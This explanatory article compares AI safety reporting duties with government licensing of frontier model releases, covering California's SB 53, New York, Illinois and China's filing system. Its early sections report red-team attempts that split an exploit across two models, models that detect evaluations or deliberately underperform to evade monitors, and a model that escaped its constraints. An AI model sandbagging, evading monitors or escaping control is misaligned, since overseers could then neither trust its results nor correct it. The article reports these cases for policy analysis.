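# Telling a Government About AI Safety Tests and Needing Its Approval: How the Two Differ Before a Model Is Released

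## Safety tests, release decisions and what a government can ask for

A company that builds a powerful artificial intelligence model usually tests it for dangers before letting customers use it, and governments increasingly want to know what the tests found. A law can give them access to the results in two ways. Under a duty of notification, the developer must give the government certain information but does not need its permission to release the model. Under a requirement of approval, the developer cannot legally release the model until the government allows it. The two can look similar because the developer sends test results to an agency before launch either way, but only a requirement of approval makes the developer wait for the agency's decision.

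### Frontier models and how developers test them

The models in question are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined them as highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" deliberately, because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. They also acknowledged that the definition was too imprecise for a regulation, and legislators have since preferred measurable criteria. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Washington think tank CSIS, US bills often define which models they cover by the computing power used in training, along with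 the cost of that computing or the developer's revenue. The European Union sets its computing threshold lower and can also designate smaller models individually.

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do dangerous things, or whether its safeguards hold. To test for dangerous capabilities, developers measure how much the model could help someone who wants to do harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had marked in advance as notable. Specialists then planned attacks with the model's help and graded it from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median grade was 2. In a hacking test, the model wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts against a flawed version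 of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, which ran without some of the browser's normal defences. Anthropic ran the hacking tests with the safeguards off, and several of the biology tests on a version of the model with its harmlessness safeguards removed, because refusals would make it harder to measure what the model can do.

In tests of the safeguards, the protections stay on and the tester tries to get past them. For the same system card, the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that sent the public model 200 requests, half harmful and half dual-use, meaning useful to defenders and attackers alike. It got useful information from two requests, both dual-use. Another contractor, Trajectory Labs, worked for about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete exploit from the model alone. In four sessions, its testers did get one by splitting the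 job into harmless-looking pieces and having a second, weaker model assemble them or supply the dangerous part.

Developers also test for loss of control, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They look for deception, attempts to evade monitoring and actions beyond what the user authorised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. These are the least settled of the safety tests, and OpenAI calls most of its danger levels for loss of control exploratory.

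### What a test cannot show

A reassuring test result does not prove a model safe. OpenAI treats the capability it finds in a round of testing as a lower bound, because better prompting and better software around the model may draw out more later. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, posted in August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. By the launch in early September, it had concluded that Astra had them.

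Alarming results are also hard to interpret. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether its models have crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, defined as giving significant help to people with basic technical training. As a precaution, it treats them as having crossed it. When three chemists graded the same model, two rated it level with a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a zero. Anthropic also plans to retire a test in which the model designs DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, because it doubts that the scores reflect whether the designs would work biologically.

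Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to match, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. The finding does not show whether the model would do this unprompted, but it makes a low score on a dangerous-capability test weaker evidence. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, which draws on the same international report, lists the more ordinary problems of inflated scores and test settings that differ from the real world.

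When a government receives test results, someone still has to weigh that evidence. Much of the disagreement between regulatory schemes is about who should do it.

### The system card and the decision to release

The public mostly learns of these tests through a system card, a document in which a developer describes a new model's capabilities, its safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. Anthropic publishes one with each model release, and the one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Developers may edit a card after release. OpenAI (2026) logged changes to its GPT-6 Astra card on 22 and 29 September, after the model's launch on 3 September. Because the card comes out with the model, a government agency that relies on it learns of a problem only after the developer has decided to release the model.

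Where no law applies, the company decides whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk.

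Policies like these are common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies, nine of which had set conditions under which they would halt a deployment. But companies can change the policies they write. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would give less careful rivals the lead. They add that the older commitment already had an escape clause. Anthropic (2026) has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not commit it to pausing. Some US states now require large developers to publish such policies, but the companies still write them.

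### Three kinds of access

Deployment means making a model available for use. Release means deployment to people outside the company, though not necessarily to everyone. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model. The public gets Fable, which on most interfaces sends requests flagged by its filters to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described this design for the previous version in June. Vetted individuals and organisations get Mythos, which has looser safeguards. OpenAI also staged its launch, at first reserving advanced cybersecurity work for a group of testers, according to its *Path to Astra*.

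A model used only by the developer's own staff has been deployed but not released. Internal use carries its own risks, since the model may have access to sensitive systems and help build its successor. OpenAI now requires Astra-class models to pass an alignment evaluation before employees may use them. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly.

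A rule about "release" has to specify which kind of access it means. The US executive order of June 2026 on frontier AI, for instance, offers the government a voluntary 30-day window of access to a model before it goes to "other trusted partners" (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If the 30 days were counted back from public launch instead, partners could get the model before the government did.

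### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In 2023 OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models, but by 2025 US federal policy had turned firmly against regulating them. According to CSIS, Anthropic's Mythos, which reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, led the Trump White House in spring 2026 to consider government review of models before release for the first time. Such a model gives an advantage to whoever gets it first, so a government that learns of it only on launch day can do little. By the end of June 2026 the United States had a voluntary review scheme and had also forced one company to suspend access to a model.

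### Five questions, and an invented case

Suppose a developer finishes its safety evaluations on 1 March and plans to release the model to the public on 15 March. One result is bad. In 100 attempts to get answers to questions about biological weapons, the safeguards failed 3 times. The developer considers the risk acceptable and wants to go ahead. The case is invented, but the failure rate is of the same order as Gray Swan's 2 in 200. What the government can do about it depends on five questions:

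1. May the developer release if the government stays silent?
2. Who must act to prevent a release?
3. Who must prove what?
4. On what grounds can the government refuse?
5. What happens to a developer that releases anyway?

Suppose a developer sends in its results on 1 March and hears nothing. Under plain notification, it can launch on 15 March. An official acknowledgement would not change this, because it confirms only that the report arrived, not that anyone has judged its contents. If the law adds a 30-day waiting period, the developer may not release the model until 31 March, but it can then do so without a reply. Under approval, it cannot release the model until the government agrees, even if it has still heard nothing by 15 June.

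The effect of government silence also determines who has to act. If the developer is free to launch, an official worried by the three failures has two weeks to find a legal power to intervene, decide to use it and perhaps defend the decision in court. The usual instrument is a stop order, by which a government or court forbids, limits or reverses a release that was otherwise lawful. If the developer needs a licence, which is the legal form of an approval and often comes with conditions, the official can do nothing and the developer has to press for a decision.

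The burden of proof matters because 3 failures in 100 attempts is thin evidence. If the attempts were independent and typical, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. If the law set the limit at 5%, these data could not establish whether the rate is above or below it. The model would therefore be released if the agency had to prove that the safeguards fail too often, and refused if the developer had to prove that they do not. Even an exact rate would leave room for argument. At a true rate of 3%, the safeguards hold 97 times in 100, but someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a better than three in four chance of getting through at least once. The count also does not show whether the three answers would have helped anyone build a weapon.

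An agency's grounds for refusing a release can matter more than its powers. If it may refuse only because of hacking risks, the biology result is irrelevant. If it may refuse only an incomplete report, a developer that candidly disclosed the three failures has done enough. An open-ended ground such as national security would let the agency block the launch. Existing texts differ a good deal on which dangers count. The US executive order selects models by their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. The state bills that CSIS compared all include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the EU adds large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

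Finally, the developer might launch on 15 March whatever the government thinks. If the only offence is failure to report, and it reported on 1 March, it has broken no law. If release without permission is itself an offence, the developer may face a fine, an order to withdraw the model or a criminal charge. If the fine is smaller than the profit from launching early, the developer can pay it and still come out ahead. An order to withdraw works only while the model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control. Once the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

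A developer with a clear legal right to launch may still hold back because the government could hurt it by cutting off contracts or by using a power that lawmakers wrote for another purpose. De facto licensing exists when no law requires approval but developers do not release without it. Identifying it means checking what companies do as well as what the statute requires.

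## The duty to report and what an acknowledgement means

Under a duty of notification, a developer breaks the law by failing to report or by reporting falsely, not by releasing the model without consent. The difference from an approval requirement can be hard to see in practice, because some reporting laws carry fines of millions of dollars, and two US states will soon forbid large developers to deploy a model before they have filed a form. These are still notification laws as long as no official can refuse to allow the release after receiving the report.

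A report's usefulness depends a lot on when it arrives. A report due before release gives officials a chance to act, if another law gives them the power to. A report due at release, like a system card, comes after the developer has decided to release the model. Periodic reports are due on set dates, which may or may not fall before a launch, and incident reports come after something has gone wrong. It also matters who receives the report. A developer can tell an agency in confidence exactly which prompts defeated a safeguard, but publishing them would be reckless. Published results reach researchers and rival companies, who may understand them better than the agency's staff do.

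### California's SB 53

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully. CSIS calls this "kill switch" one of the bill's most controversial provisions, and none of the newer state bills contains it. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, later introduced SB 53. According to his July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the new bill drew on the "trust, but verify" approach of a working group that Newsom had convened. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

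The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The bill places heavier duties on "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and its penalty clause mentions only them.

Before or when it deploys a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can do this in a system card. Developers do not have to file their pre-release test results with anyone. Deployment here means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a launch restricted to vetted customers also triggers the duty to publish.

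California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, does receive two kinds of information. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, a large developer sends the agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. A company that works with a model in-house for months before launch may therefore have to tell the state about the model's risks before the public has access. This is the closest SB 53 comes to a report before release. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

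The definitions are narrow. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Most types of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a death after someone steals the model's weights. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

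The Office must review the incident reports, and it may pass them on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027 it will also produce an anonymised annual summary. SB 53 does not let the Office demand another test, attach conditions or delay a release. The Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Act allows courts to issue injunctions only to protect employees from retaliation.

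One of the violations goes beyond reporting. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and they face the same fine if they don't follow it. If a company has written that it will not release a model without certain safeguards, releasing one without them is a violation. The state thus enforces a limit that it neither wrote nor approved. The company may change the limit if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

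### New York and Illinois

Most of this reappears, often word for word, in New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (formerly SB 315). According to the law-firm briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), amendments signed in March 2026 brought the New York law closer to California's but kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The three laws share thresholds for computing power and revenue, and differ mainly as follows.

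| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
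| Filing before deployment | None | Company details, every two years | Company details, every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power to delay a release over test results | None | None | None |

The filing requirement looks most like a licence. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, not the safety of its models, and the section gives no power to reject a company as unsafe. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1%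 of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Illinois has copied the section almost unchanged.

An obstructive office could still in effect withhold permission by repeatedly returning the statement as incomplete, because the statement must contain all the information the office requires. New York's office can also consider adding reporting and publication duties by regulation, though the text does not extend this power to approvals.

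From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the Act's transparency rules, including the duty to follow their own frameworks. The auditor sees unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the company. The company then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report, with redactions. The auditor does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and even a highly critical audit does not oblige anyone to withdraw a model.

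It is also unclear who will do this work. An opinion article, The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), points out that the Act requires auditors to be competent but not licensed, certified or registered. Accounting firms know how to audit compliance and can hire people who understand frontier models, but it is hard for them to work that expertise into an audit method that satisfies both the independence rules and generally accepted auditing standards. The specialist testing laboratories have the expertise, but many have research relationships with the companies they would examine. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, California Governor Newsom signed two further laws in September 2026, one setting up a framework for independent audits and the other a state registry of AI auditors.

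John Bailey compares the three states in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He thinks mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The EU imposes reporting duties and can also restrict models, a power none of the three states has given its agency.

### The federal duty of 2023 to 2025

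The states took their computing threshold from a federal reporting duty that no longer exists. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. They had to report their training activities, how they protected their model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Congress had passed no law on the subject, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute that allows the government to survey industry about its capacity to meet defence needs. Wilfully refusing to answer such a survey is a crime, but it was not a crime to release a model that had done badly in its red-team tests.

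In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Companies would have reported the large training runs they had carried out or planned for the next six months, then answered the bureau's questions, including any about red-team results. Because the reports were tied to a model's training rather than its launch, the government could have learned of a dangerous result well before release, and earlier than under any of the three state laws, but the rule would not have given it the power to stop the launch.

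Critics objected mainly that Congress had written the Defense Production Act to secure military supplies, and that a standing survey of a commercial industry stretched it too far. They also worried about the burden on companies and about keeping so many trade secrets in one government office. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order. Yet Hyperdimensional's *Here's what I think we should do*, an essay in favor of rethinking much of the federal AI safety bureaucracy, ranked the reporting requirements among the order's most important provisions. It proposed a replacement order that would keep them, with a threshold that rises over time. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, while the Commerce rule was still a proposal.

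### What an acknowledgement implies

An acknowledgement protects the developer if someone later accuses it of missing a deadline, but it is not an endorsement of the report's contents. None of the three state laws requires the agency to send one. The nearest equivalent is the list that New York and Illinois must each publish of companies that have filed disclosure statements. Appearing on it shows only that a company has handed in its ownership and contact details. A developer that advertised its listing as a sign of safety might well break the ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

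An acknowledgement stays neutral only if officials must issue it. If a company may not act until it has a receipt, and the agency can withhold that receipt, the receipt is an approval. This problem reached the French courts in 1971.

If an agency receives an alarming report and does nothing, and people later die, the agency's silence gives the developer little legal protection. All three laws leave a developer's other legal duties intact, so it would struggle to defend a negligence claim by arguing that the state knew and raised no objection. The report could be the plaintiff's best evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

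The agency also faces little risk of being held liable in court. California's Government Code shields public bodies from liability for failing to enforce a law, although they can be liable for injuries that result from neglecting a mandatory duty. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, so a victim might have a case if nobody had opened the report. The victim would probably not have one if staff had read it and decided to wait, because SB 53 does not require them to do anything more.

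The political consequences could be worse. An agency with a warning in its files cannot plausibly claim it didn't know, which gives officials a reason to call the company even when they have no power over it. But this pressure depends on someone finding out about the warning. All three laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and the annual summaries must leave out anything that would identify the company.

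### The invented case under SB 53

The developer in the earlier example finishes its tests on 1 March, finds that its biological-weapons safeguards failed 3 times in 100, and wants to launch on 15 March. We assume that the company and the model are both large enough for SB 53 to apply in full.

On 1 March the company does not have to report anything to the state. The failures occurred in a test and hurt nobody, so they are not a critical safety incident. They concern what outside users might do, so they probably do not belong in the quarterly summary of internal risks either. By 15 March the company must publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results on its website, where the Office of Emergency Services and the public can read it.

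The company has a lot of discretion over how it writes the summary. The definition of catastrophic risk requires expert-level help with a weapon and excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. If the company believes the three answers gave no more than a textbook would, it might mention them only briefly. It may also redact details that would endanger public safety, as long as it describes and justifies the redaction where it safely can and keeps the original for five years. It must not mislead its readers, but a statement made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances is not an offence.

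The main legal constraint is the company's own framework. If the company has promised not to release any model whose safeguards fail more than 1% of the time, it risks a fine of up to $1 million for releasing this one, though 3 failures in 100 attempts would not prove that the true rate exceeds 1%. If it has promised only to apply appropriate safeguards, the Attorney General would find it hard to prove a violation. The company could loosen its promise on 14 March and would then have until 13 April to publish the new version and its reasons. By then the model would have been on the market for four weeks.

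In New York the company would also need a current disclosure statement, which would not mention the three failures. In Illinois, starting in 2028, an auditor might conclude months later that the launch had violated the framework. No agency in any of the three states could postpone the launch.

### Does reporting change what developers do?

The argument for reporting laws is that governments don't yet know enough about AI to regulate it well. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, describes an evidence dilemma in which governments may entrench bad rules if they regulate too early and leave people exposed if they wait. Disclosure is meant to produce the evidence they need to regulate well later, so on this view a reporting law can succeed even if it doesn't change any launches. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives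 a similar account of why California chose transparency over direct control.

Its supporters also expect it to affect conduct in the meantime, partly because a company that must publish its safety rules and follow them faces legal consequences, as well as embarrassment, if it breaks them. Developers have already responded. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, and designed it to match the requirements of all three states. This is good evidence that reporting laws change what companies write down, but weaker evidence that they change what companies release.

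Publicity should matter most for the less careful developers. The big companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but the California legislature found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A common format makes it easier to see who has skipped a test, and customers, investors and journalists can ask why.

Employees can check a published claim against what they know, and SB 53 protects those who speak up. An employee who sues needs to show only that the warning contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the warning. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter. Illinois has similar protections, although CSIS notes that RAISE has none.

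Critics say late changes weakened several of these mechanisms. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. According to CSIS, legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators to the bill in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills moved away from liability and towards transparency after the fight over SB 1047. In all three states, only the Attorney General can sue for the main civil penalties, and a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

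Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection under SB 53. The final text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team can still rely on California's general whistleblower law when reporting a violation, but SB 53 does not protect her if she reports a serious danger that breaks no law.

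A report may also prompt no further action. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, observes that the state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its constraints and done things that might be crimes if a person did them. A Los Angeles Times column, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), complained that people largely treated this as a mistake to learn from, with no new rules to prevent a repeat. The same column describes a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress the week the news broke, so attention to such incidents may yet produce rules, though too late to affect the model that caused this one.

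The critics seem right about cases like the invented one. A reporting law can catch a company that conceals a bad result or ignores its own rules, but this developer has been honest and has accepted a risk that an official might reject. Publication would deter it only if it expected customers or the press to care about a 3% failure rate. There is little evidence either way, since SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the other two laws have not yet taken effect. California's first annual summary of incidents, due in January 2027, may not help much, because it will be anonymised and won't cover launches that a company reconsidered.

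Some of the weaknesses could be remedied without requiring government approval. Legislators could require developers to preserve evidence after an incident and to report near misses, and Ziosi and colleagues argue that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The computing threshold may also need revising, since more efficient training can give a smaller model dangerous capabilities. SB 53 allows for this by having the Department of Technology recommend each year whether to update the definitions. States could also require developers to file their test results some weeks before launch. The developer in the invented case already has its results on 1 March, so filing them then would take little extra work and would give officials two weeks to ask questions and try to persuade the company to wait.

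## The licence: forbidden unless permitted

Officials who only receive test results before a launch can try to persuade the developer to wait, but under a licensing system they can refuse permission. Such a system bans release in general, and the government then lifts the ban for one applicant at a time. A driving licence works the same way. It gives its holder a right to drive only because the law forbids driving without one.

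### The parts of a licence

Suppose a legislature forbids anyone to release a frontier model without an agency's permission. The developer in the invented case, whose safeguards failed in 3 of 100 attempts to get help with biological weapons, must apply and submit its evidence. The agency compares the evidence with a standard, such as a failure rate of no more than 5%, and decides whether to allow the release. It may attach conditions, such as limiting the model to vetted customers. The permission may lapse after a year unless the developer renews it, and the agency can withdraw it if the developer breaks a condition or later tests contradict the application.

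The applicant usually carries the burden of proof. In American administrative law, an applicant generally has to satisfy the agency that they qualify for a licence, according to USLegal's *Licensing by Administrative Agencies*. This affects how much testing a developer does. A strict agency would reject 3 failures in 100 attempts as too uncertain but accept 15 in 500. The failure rate is 3% in both cases, but the larger sample lowers the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to about 4.9%.

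Carpenter and Ezell (2024) describe this effect more generally in *An FDA for AI?*, which examines whether the US Food and Drug Administration's system for approving medicines could work for frontier AI. A regulator probably sets a higher standard for launching a product than the company would set for itself, so companies test more than they otherwise would and keep closer to the regulator's methods. Most of the cost of such a system therefore comes from the tests, and relatively little from the agency's decision. Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" only for systems that combine compulsory testing with a veto based on the results. An agency with only the veto would have to decide without reliable evidence.

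A licence always needs a ban on releasing the model without permission and a decision by the agency on whether to give that permission. Without the ban, a developer could release the model even after the agency turned it down. The decision is needed because the developer could otherwise satisfy the law on its own, as it can with New York's disclosure statement. A licence may still have no expiry date and a standard as vague as "the public interest".

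### "Other form of permission"

Governments often give licences other names. The US *Administrative Procedure Act* (1946), which governs how federal agencies make decisions, defines a licence to include all or part of any "agency permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption or other form of permission" (now 5 U.S.C. § 551(8)).

The closing words show that each listed item is a way for an agency to allow something. A clearance letter or even an email would count if the developer could not lawfully release its model without it, but a mere acknowledgement would not. Since "registration" is on the list, a permission that an agency calls a registration is still a licence. But a company that has registered does not necessarily hold a licence, because the registration may not permit anything.

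The classification affects how an agency must treat applicants and licence holders. The next paragraph of the Act, as published in OpenJurist's *5 USC 551*, extends "licensing" to the whole process of granting, refusing, renewing, limiting and withdrawing a licence, and of attaching conditions to it. Section 558 then requires an agency to deal with applications within a reasonable time. Before withdrawing a licence, the agency must normally warn the holder in writing and give it a chance to comply, though there are exceptions for wilful violations and for dangers to public health or safety. A developer whose request a federal official has left unanswered would therefore want a court to find that the official was running a licensing scheme. The Act binds only US federal agencies, but its test, which looks at what a document does rather than what it is called, is just as useful for Chinese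 or Indian rules.

### Licensing a model, a developer or an auditor

A legislature that wants licences must also decide who or what needs one. It could require a licence for each model, for the company that builds models, or for the outside auditor who checks them. The invented case would have a different outcome under each.

| | Model licence | Developer licence | Auditor licence |
|---|---|---|---|
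| What the agency examines | One model's test results and safeguards | The company's staff, security and procedures | The auditor's competence and independence |
| What the ban covers | Releasing that model | Releasing any covered model | Carrying out official audits |
| Role of the 3 failures in 100 | May be a reason to refuse | Matter only if they breach a licence condition | The auditor weighs them; the agency does not |
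| Effect of withdrawal | Takes one model off the market | Stops all the company's covered models | Removes the auditor and leaves the models alone |

Drug regulators examine the product even more than the company. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this depends on being able to identify the product, which is fairly easy with a molecule. A model is harder to identify, because its developer can retrain it, change its filters or connect it to new tools after launch. Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, a model licence would have to cover the safeguards as well. The agency would also need a rule about how large a change requires a new application. A strict rule would overwhelm the agency with applications for minor updates, while a loose one would let a company turn a licensed model into a quite different one without a new application.

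A developer licence avoids that problem because the agency examines the company once and then supervises it, much as a bank regulator does. Its weakness is that a careful company can still build a dangerous model, but the agency can threaten to withdraw a licence that covers everything the company sells. Model licences also give the agency some hold over the whole company. Carpenter and Ezell note that even a profitable drug company has reason to behave well towards the regulator, because its future income depends on approvals it does not have yet.

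Licensing auditors does not restrict release unless the law gives their findings some force. If Illinois licensed its auditors, an unfavourable audit there would still not stop a launch. If a law prohibited release without a licensed auditor's certificate, auditors could block a release, and the government would control only which auditors had that power.

Carpenter and Ezell also list proposals to license the training of models and the operation of large data centres. A training licence must be issued before there is a model to test, so the agency could judge only the company and its plans.

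### China: what a "filing" does

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) jointly with six other bodies. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which include most public chatbots and image generators, to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm under rules from 2022. The Chinese word for filing, *bei'an* (备案), suggests putting something on record.

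Read literally, Article 17 requires companies to notify the regulator. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose what appears in a news feed, give a company ten working days after launch to file and require the regulator to accept a complete file within 30 working days. An April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures would have required companies to apply for a security assessment before offering a service, but Article 17 as adopted leaves out the word "before". The ministries also had a legal reason to avoid wording that implied permission. China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let ministries create licences through their own rules, and the Interim Measures are ministerial rules.

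Chinese officials have nevertheless built something much closer to a licence. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes two parallel procedures, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The original algorithm filing is largely a formality. Generative AI products open to the public generally also go through a second, "large model" filing, in which officials test the model before launch, sometimes over several rounds, until they are satisfied with its behaviour. The lawyers disagreed about some details, including whether companies or officials start the second procedure. One of them said that practice had come first and formal law-making might follow.

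Bit Wise quotes two scholars who had reached opposite conclusions. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who had observed that many companies now only had to register their security assessments with local offices and did not need a licence. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had in practice turned registration into something like licensing by refusing to accept a registration until they were satisfied with the model's safety.

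The best evidence for Sheehan's view comes from a local government. The Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies in that city, sets out the large-model filing in six steps:

1. The company contacts the provincial internet regulator and obtains a form.
2. It prepares its documents according to the form and the assessment criteria.
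3. It runs its own assessment, writes it up and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the documents and the accounts to the provincial regulator.
5. The provincial regulator checks the documents and tests the model. If the model passes, the file goes to the national regulator. If it does not, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
6. The national regulator repeats the document check and carries out a technical review. A company that passes receives a filing number, and one that fails has to file again.

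In the sixth step, the national regulator decides whether an applicant passes its test, and an agency that only kept records would have no reason to fail anyone. On this evidence, the large-model filing is in practice an approval. Zhang's description better fits other parts of the system, particularly the lighter procedure for apps that call an already filed model through its programming interface. Those apps only need to register with the local office, and the Guangzhou guide does not ask them for a security assessment report.

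### How often officials say no

The latest notice of accepted filings, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October 2026. In September and October, 133 services completed filing and 224 applications completed registration. Bit Wise reported 190 filed models in 2024.

The regulator publishes only successful applications, so nobody outside the government knows how many have failed. According to one of Bit Wise's lawyers, it is not really possible to fail. A company that doesn't pass adjusts its model and tries again, and some may repeat this for a long time. In May 2024 the news outlet 36kr estimated that only about 45% of China's 305 models had been successfully registered. The other 55% were not necessarily refused, since academic institutions had built 60 of the models and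 may never have meant to launch them.

A company that never receives a formal refusal also has very little to challenge in court. Chinese legal scholars have worried about this. 王 (2023), in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, a study of administrative filings in general, argues that a true filing obliges people to supply information so that officials can supervise them, but forbids nothing, and that "filing-style licensing" is one of the abuses that harm businesses. 刘 (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, reports that the legal nature of algorithm filing is still in dispute and wants it treated as a purely factual act, though 王 rejects that classification for filings. If 刘 is right, an official who withholds a filing number to stop a launch is using a power that filing does not provide. The disagreement does not seem to have slowed the regulator so far.

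### The standard behind the filing

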